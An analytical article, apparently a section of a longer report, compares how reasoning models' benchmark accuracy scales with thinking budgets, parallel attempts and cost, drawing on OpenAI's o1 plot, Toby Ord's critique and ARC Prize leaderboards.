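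The declines are small. One AIME problem out of 60 is worth 1.7 points, so the 0.9-point drop is less than one problem and could not come from a single deterministic run at each budget. The GPQA Diamond drop is about five questions. The shrinking gains before the peak are much clearer than the fall after it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gives some support for a real decline. It imposed minimums of 256 to 16,384 thinking tokens and found that accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME did not rise steadily with the minimum.

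With a higher limit, a model can also reach the right answer to a question and then switch to a wrong one. In Lorup's tests, however, later changes of answer helped on balance. Stopping Qwen3.5-9B as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed would have lowered its score by between 2.4 and 9.2 points.

The largest declines come from tasks designed to cause them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B. In one task, the prompt mentions two objects, adds some irrelevant mathematics and asks how many objects there are, so the answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85 to 90% with long reasoning, in which it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. The amount of thinking was set partly by the prompt, which included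 phrases such as "think harder" and a stated token budget, so the experiment did not test a simple cut-off.

Gema and colleagues also let the models choose how long to reason, then ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, since models write more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. But even on a single question, a chain of reasoning may be long because the model has already made a mistake. On logic puzzles, o3-mini became more accurate at higher effort levels, yet its longer answers to the same puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones. So a larger budget won't necessarily lower the score, even when long chains are often wrong. On the standard arithmetic benchmarks in the study, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

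## Comparing the curves with OpenAI's o1 plot

OpenAI published the best-known chart of this kind on 12 September 2024, five months before Anthropic's. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, has two side-by-side plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis. The first plot shows the compute used to train o1 by reinforcement learning, and the second shows test-time compute. Neither compute axis has numbers.

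In its caption, OpenAI claims only that performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, made a stronger claim a day later. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described the relationship between accuracy and test-time compute as log-linear.

### What an unnumbered axis can show

A logarithmic axis can reveal ratios even without numbers, because its small tick marks bunch together before each power of ten and then spread out again. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads both axes as covering a factor of almost exactly 100. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, also reproduces a later version of the plots in which OpenAI added relative numbers, and these confirm the reading. Accuracy in the test-time plot rises from roughly 20% to 80%. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so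 the slope is

$$s = \frac{80 - 20}{\log_2 100} \approx 9.0 \text{ points per doubling of compute}$$

The slope in OpenAI's plot is per doubling of compute, not per doubling of tokens. In most language models, each new token takes more computation than the one before because the model has to process more preceding text, so doubling the compute produces somewhat less than twice as many tokens. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it varied the compute. Cutting reasoning chains short could produce a quite different curve from training a model to write shorter ones.

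The relative numbers also don't show how many tokens the plot starts at. It might run from 300 tokens to 30,000, or from 1,000 to 100,000, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from it how well o1 does with 8,000 tokens. The accuracy is unclear too. OpenAI gives o1's score on AIME 2024 as 74.4% at its maximal test-time compute setting, but by Ord's reading the plot reaches about 80%, possibly because it uses other exams or another version of the model.

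Developers could not fill in the missing values on the plot's axis by running o1 at a series of budgets, because OpenAI had fixed the amount of thinking and hidden the setting, as ARC Prize complained at the time. Hugh Zhang tried to rebuild the plot with o1-mini, a smaller model, by asking it for different amounts of thinking. Such an experiment can match token counts to o1-mini's accuracy, but not to o1's.

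### Why the training plot is a different experiment

Each point on the training plot is a different version of o1, trained with more reinforcement learning than the one before, whereas all the points on a budget curve come from the same model. A developer also pays for training only once but pays for thinking on every question.

Some of the improvement in the training plot may also come from longer thinking. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of longer chains of thought, and OpenAI doesn't state how much thinking it allowed each version. Ord estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains were about 30 times as long as those of the model it was probably developed from, and that the extra length produced most of the improvement.

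The training plot is also flatter. Accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% as training compute grows 100-fold, or 5.0 points per doubling. Ord concludes that a climb from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training compute but only 100 times the test-time compute. In a later OpenAI chart of o1 and o3 in training, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000, which fits this estimate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt", because Ord had to read the slopes off a few points on an axis without numbers. It adds that a better training algorithm can more than double such a slope. The caution about reading slopes applies equally to the figure of 9 points per doubling of test-time compute.

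### The o1 plot beside the 2025 charts

| | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Test-time compute | Thinking tokens, probably those used | Thinking budget | Thinking budget |
| Numbered | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of thinking | Not disclosed | Budget, usually not used up | Budget, loosely followed | Cut-off at the budget |
| Benchmark | AIME, year not given | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 and 2025, LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond |
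| Developer's description | "smoothly improves" | "improves logarithmically" | "significantly higher accuracy" | "scalable and smooth" |

It is fair to compare the general shape of the curves. In all four cases, accuracy keeps rising over a wide range of compute or tokens, and later gains take far more of either than early ones. Models from three other developers behaved much as o1 did, so the shape is not unique to o1.

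Comparing slopes is much riskier. Ord finds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on a different set of AIME-style problems also climbs at a rate equivalent to going from 20% to 80% over a 100-fold increase. But that increase is measured in tokens for Claude and in compute for o1, so the two rates are less comparable than they appear.

The starting score also affects the slope, as it did for Gemini and Qwen3. If the S-curve that Nguyen and colleagues fitted has a ceiling of 100% and climbs from 20% to 80% as compute grows a hundredfold, then $\kappa \approx 0.60$. A doubling of compute that starts at 50% then adds 10.3 points, and one that starts at 80% adds 5.9. Over five doublings from 65%, where the axis of Gemini's AIME 2025 panel begins, the curve gains an average of 5.7 points per doubling and ends at 94%. This average is close to the panel's limit of about 5, so Gemini could be following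 nearly the same curve as o1, but further along it.

Efficiency can't be compared, because that would require knowing how many tokens o1 used or what they cost. The plateaus can't be compared either, because OpenAI stopped before the curve levelled off. The points on the o1 plot lie close to a straight line, which Ord takes to be the middle of a longer S-curve.

### One long chain or many attempts

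A budget curve measures serial compute, in which the model writes one chain of reasoning and a larger budget allows a longer one. Parallel compute pays for many separate attempts at the same question, and then needs a rule for choosing one answer. OpenAI published o1's AIME 2024 results under both:

| Method | Score | Problems solved, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 74% | 11.1 |
| Majority vote over 64 attempts | 83% | 12.5 |
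| Best of 1,000 attempts, chosen by a learned scoring function | 93% | 13.9 |

A majority vote takes the most common answer. If a model gets a question right on 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different, pass@1 counts the question as 0.4, while the vote nearly always gets it right. If half the attempts give the same wrong answer, the vote usually fails. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so wrong answers tend to differ. On GPQA Diamond, where each question offers only a few options, voting raised o1's score by 0.7 points, from 77.3% to 78.0%. The small number of options can't fully explain the small gain, since o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released, gained 5.0 points from voting on the same test.

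A scoring function can pick out a correct answer that only a few attempts reached. OpenAI entered a model built on o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. The model scored 213 points with submissions selected by OpenAI's software, and would have averaged 156 with submissions selected at random.

Sixty-four attempts take six doublings of compute, so voting raised o1's AIME accuracy by about 1.5 points per doubling. Re-ranking 1,000 attempts gained about 1.9 points per doubling, excluding the compute used by the scoring function. Both figures are well below 9.0, but they start from 74%, where there is less left to gain.

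Anthropic ran similar experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model reached 84.8% on GPQA with the compute of 256 attempts, a learned scoring model and a budget of 64,000 tokens per attempt, or up to 16.4 million thinking tokens per question. Anthropic did not offer parallel attempts in the released model, so customers could not get this result by raising the token budget.

Neither company's parallel result belongs on a thinking-budget curve. Each of the 64 attempts has the same budget as a single attempt, so the voted score would appear directly above the single-attempt score, as if the extra 9 points had required no extra tokens. On an axis of total tokens, it would be 64 times further to the right. Waiting time also differs, because separate attempts can run at the same time, while a longer chain has to be generated in sequence.

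### Ord's criticism of the straight line

Before studying the slopes, Ord had raised a more basic objection in an essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025). People are used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as those of Moore's law, where a straight line means exponential progress. The o1 plot has a logarithmic horizontal axis instead, so a straight line means exponentially growing costs.

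Ord calls exponential cost the characteristic signature of brute force, which he describes as trying the most basic approach again and again. In the 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues did this by running language models up to thousands of times per problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Their curves also looked straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80% of problems solved. ARC Prize had pointed to a similar case in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write up to 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle, and accuracy rose log-linearly with the number of programs.

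It is easy to see how repeated sampling produces such a line. If a model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the expected share of $N$ questions that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$C(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\bigr]$$

Suppose a model has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/1,024 of solving each of ten questions in a single attempt. It becomes likely to solve a question within $k$ attempts once $k$ is near $1/p_i$, so each doubling of the attempts adds roughly one more solved question. The share solved rises from 25% at 4 attempts to 81% at 256, with each doubling adding between 8.8 and 9.6 points. That is about the slope of the o1 plot, although the model doesn't think for longer on any attempt.

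Ord underplays a difference between the o1 plot and plots of repeated sampling. Repeated sampling counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, which requires something that can recognise the right answer, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests. The o1 plot shows pass@1, where the model must give a single answer, so a straight line there is a better result than one under repeated sampling. Ord does guess that o1 beats brute force but finds little evidence for it in the plot, and that seems right based on the plot alone.

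Ord would count a steeper line, or a curve that levels off at a higher score, as real progress. A curve that only shifts left means the system reaches the same score with less compute by a constant factor, which is a modest gain when the compute required grows exponentially. To distinguish these cases, a developer should plot the new and old systems over overlapping amounts of compute, and include results for repeated sampling and human performance.

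The 2025 charts allow only limited comparisons. Their axes have numbers, so a reader can compare Gemini and Qwen3 on AIME 2025 at similar budgets, though a token doesn't cost the same on both. But each chart shows only one model, without its predecessor at the same budgets, and none includes a repeated-sampling baseline on the budget axis. A useful comparison would be one chain of 32,000 tokens against a majority vote over eight chains of 4,000. Anthropic had measured both serial and parallel compute, but it charted serial compute on AIME and parallel compute on GPQA.

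OpenAI later published charts with overlapping models, o1 with o3 and then o3 with GPT-5. Ord reads them as showing that each new model needed about a third as many tokens as the last for the same score. By his test, that is the least impressive kind of progress. The test may be too harsh, though, because such shifts accumulate. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 every year. On a line that gains 9 points per doubling, a fivefold saving adds about 21 points at the same cost.

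### Comparing models by cost

ARC Prize has built its comparisons around cost since it tested o3. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* required every reported result to include efficiency, because the amount of test-time compute now varied. The current *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and connects each model's points at different reasoning levels. According to the accompanying text, these lines typically level off as thinking time increases.

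Plotting accuracy against cost lets readers compare long reasoning chains with parallel attempts, and it also shows which settings change very little. In June 2025, ARC Prize ran a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 for *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. With a budget of about 1,000 thinking tokens, the model scored 3.4% at $0.804 per task. The entry without a stated budget scored 3.8% at $0.813. ARC Prize found that Gemini followed budgets only very loosely, while Claude kept to them better.

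Published results for newer models often lack the costs needed to calculate a slope. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 46.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort, 56.0% at high and 61.4% at max, but gives a cost only for max, $0.04 per task. Going from high to max added about half as many points as going from low to high, but without the other two costs, a reader can't tell whether the increase in compute was also smaller.

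More thinking can even make a task cheaper. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these results for its standard test set-up:

| Effort level | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 |
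| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

From medium upward, each increase in effort raised the score and lowered the cost, so with cost on the horizontal axis, the line through those points moves left as it rises. The model probably worked out the games sooner at higher effort and wasted fewer moves. In a second set-up, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests, all six effort levels scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so more effort could barely improve the score.

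Costs also depend on prices. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A price cut like this moves a model to the left on a cost chart even if it thinks for as long as before. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, therefore has good reason to compare output tokens per task as well. But token counts don't reflect that a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.
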